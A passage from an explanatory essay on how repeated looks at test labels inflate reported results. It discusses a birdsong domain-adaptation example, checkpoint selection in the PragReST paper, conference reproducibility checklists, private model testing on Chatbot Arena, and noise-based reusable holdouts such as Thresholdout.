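Adaptation appears to add 12.6 points with the oracle, but a user without labels could expect 6.1 points from the validator. A user with 500 labels would do better to train on them. The validator's result is label-free only if the group picked the validator without target labels. If the group tried ten validators and kept the one whose selected model was most accurate on the 500 recordings, that decision could convey up to 3.3 bits of information about the labels.

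The 200 earlier looks weaken every claim in the table. If the group had planned both loss functions from the start, the final choice would be among 1,200 candidates and would convey at most 10.2 bits. But if the first scores gave the group the idea for the second loss function, target labels influenced the method itself, including its default setting, and there is no similarly small limit. An accuracy score on 500 recordings can take 501 values and so can convey about 9 bits, which means 200 looks could in principle reveal all 1,661 bits in the labels. The group may still say that it trained the weights without target labels. To make a zero-label claim, it would have to test the finished method on a different target, such as recordings from wetlands.

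### A selection set written by the model

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents its choice of checkpoints unusually well. Its method, PragReST, trains a language model to recognise implied meanings. For example, someone who mentions a creased shirt may be asking someone else to iron it. The model writes its own training questions and answers. During reinforcement learning, a copy of the original model judges whether new answers are correct.

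The training program saves a checkpoint after every step, which gives fewer than 100 per run. Park and colleagues choose among them as follows:

1. Have the model write a fresh set of questions, separately from the training set.
2. Draw 100 questions for each of six kinds of inference, and discard any that also appear in the training data.
3. Test every checkpoint on the same questions, using the judge that supplied the training rewards.
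4. Keep the checkpoint with the most correct answers, or the later one if there is a tie.

The selection set shares no questions with the four test benchmarks, so this step uses none of their labels. On the three benchmarks scored by accuracy, the average rose by 5.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

The judge agreed with people on only 80 of 100 answers, so a checkpoint could be selected because it scores well on the judge's mistakes. This would give users a worse model, but it would not introduce target labels.

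Park and colleagues also state that they did not tune the judge's threshold or the reward weights on the benchmarks. They checked the threshold against the 100 answers, which two of them had marked by hand, so they did use some human labels from a related task. They list the learning rates and numbers of epochs without explaining how they chose them. Readers therefore know that the choice of checkpoint used no benchmark labels, but can't be sure that the choice of learning rates and numbers of epochs didn't.

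### What conferences ask for

Conference checklists already cover part of this information. In the *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 computational linguistics conference, ACL asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range of each hyperparameter, and the method and criterion for choosing values. In its 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist*, AAAI, a general AI conference, asked whether a paper gives the number and range of values tried during development and the selection criterion. Researchers could answer "yes", "partial", "no" or "NA". IJCAI, another general AI conference, included the same item in its 2025 and 2026 checklists.

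The birdsong group could meet this item by reporting that it tried 40 settings and kept the most accurate model. It would not have to mention that it measured accuracy on the target, or that it also chose among 25 checkpoints from each run.

The 2026 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, includes questions about how researchers chose their hyperparameters and whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for instance because of failed runs. An answer about computing could alert readers to abandoned work, but it doesn't show how often the researchers looked at target scores. NeurIPS automatically rejects papers without the checklist, although answering "no" to an item is generally not a reason for rejection.

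For its 2026 competitions, NeurIPS asks whether the held-out parts and ranking rules are unambiguous and whether there are safeguards against overfitting and gaming. None of these checklist items directly covers whether the labels used for selection came from the target task. One added question could cover which target results influenced the method, its settings or its checkpoints, and how many times the developers looked at them.

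### Hidden labels and private leaderboard entries

Disclosure depends on developers keeping honest and complete records. A benchmark can reduce this dependence by hiding its test labels and limiting submissions, as RAFT does by scoring entries once a week. Developers can still choose among their submissions. One entry a week for a year gives 52 candidates, and picking the best conveys up to 5.7 bits of information about the labels. If the test inputs are public, developers can also label them by hand.

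Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that scores language models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Some of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

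Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could contribute to scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, a gap due entirely to luck, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

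Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would be roughly 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which makes their simulations harder to interpret.

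Private testing can also supply training data, because Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Disclosing only the number of private versions would not reveal this use.

Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. By the same calculation as before, the best of three identical models would score about 9 points too high. A company could still test many more versions over several months, so the limit works best if all the scores are public.

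Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. A score based on votes from before a model's release remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the final score used only the new votes, it would no longer include the luck from private selection, but the policy doesn't specify this. Even then, the company would keep the gain from selecting its best version, and the policy doesn't require it to disclose how many versions it tested.

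Companies that want a public listing before release must now confirm that they will release the same model that was tested. Arena had earlier criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### A test set that answers with noise

A benchmark can also reveal less each time someone asks for a score. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a labelled test set that analysts can query only through an algorithm. Their main version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

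1. Set a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget of corrections.
2. Measure each submitted model on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the threshold, adjusted by some random noise, report the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
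5. Stop answering once the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with random labels, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 attributes per example. The analyst built a classifier from 500 attributes that were related to the labels in both sets. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout set, which the analyst had already used to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes really were related to the labels, and the analyst could still find a good classifier.

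The mathematical guarantee allows a huge number of queries if few of them count against the budget. But even with a budget of one, the formula requires about 7 million holdout examples to keep errors below five points across 1,000 queries at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these values for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less data. Still, 500 labelled recordings would probably be too few.

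In domain adaptation, a model's accuracy on garden recordings will often differ from its accuracy in the forest even without overfitting, so most queries could use some of the budget. The algorithm can start from a different estimate, such as a validator's, but this helps only if that estimate is usually close to target accuracy.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding noise of this kind as an alternative to limiting an oracle's queries. The noise would limit optimistic bias and prevent developers from learning much about individual labels, but they could still obtain a selection gain. Suppose two checkpoints have accuracies of 48% and 58%, and the benchmark adds Laplace noise with an average size of two points to each score. A developer who picks the higher reported score will still choose the better checkpoint about 99% of the time, because the noise is small compared with the ten-point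 difference.

A second algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. A benchmark could use it to tell developers whether a new model beats the current best by at least two points. With 1,000 questions and at most ten "yes" answers, the replies convey no more than about 78 bits. That is much less than 1,000 reported accuracies could convey, but even one "yes" can identify a much better model.

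### New targets and checks of the code

Developers can't tune on target data that organisers collect after the developers freeze their method. For a zero-label claim, the target also has to be new. Fresh forest recordings would not be enough for the birdsong model, because the group used forest labels to choose it. Wetland recordings would show how well the frozen settings work on a target the group never used. But a single new target could be unusually easy or hard, and later developers can tune on it once its labels are public.

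Outside researchers can also compare a paper with its code, which is how the audit of domain adaptation papers found widespread mismatches. This requires developers to release the training code, the script that chose the model, and the scores that script used. Even then, nobody can find deleted runs or choices the developers made after glancing at a graph. A benchmark that keeps the labels on its own server can log every request for a score, which makes missing runs easier to detect, but it can't record whether developers looked at other labelled data from the same target.

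### The cost of better evidence

Most of the written disclosures take very little work, because a training program can record each setting, checkpoint and score automatically. The birdsong group has already trained its 1,000 candidates, so it can add label-free scores without training more models. The supervised baseline needs extra training and some care, because the group has to tune it within the same 500 labels. Fixing the setting and stopping point in advance reduces computing, since one run replaces 40.

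Repeating a whole search takes much more compute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for the first version of DomainBed, partly because they repeated every search three times. Yu and colleagues reduced the number of models from 60 to 12 for each combination of algorithm and domains by searching ten settings once, then training the best one twice more with new seeds. However, the error bars no longer show how much the result depends on a lucky search.

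For the birdsong group, three full searches would take 120 training runs, while the less intensive approach would take 42. NeurIPS accepts heavy compute requirements as a reason for omitting error bars, and small research groups may need that exception. But reporting the selection rule and the number of looks takes no extra training, so compute isn't a good reason to omit them. Conferences could require both from everyone and expect repeated searches mainly for large benchmarks that many researchers rely on.

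New target labels also take people's time. If an expert needs one minute per recording, labelling 2,000 wetland recordings would take about 33 hours. Several research groups could share this work by freezing their methods before the same deadline and testing them on the same recordings.
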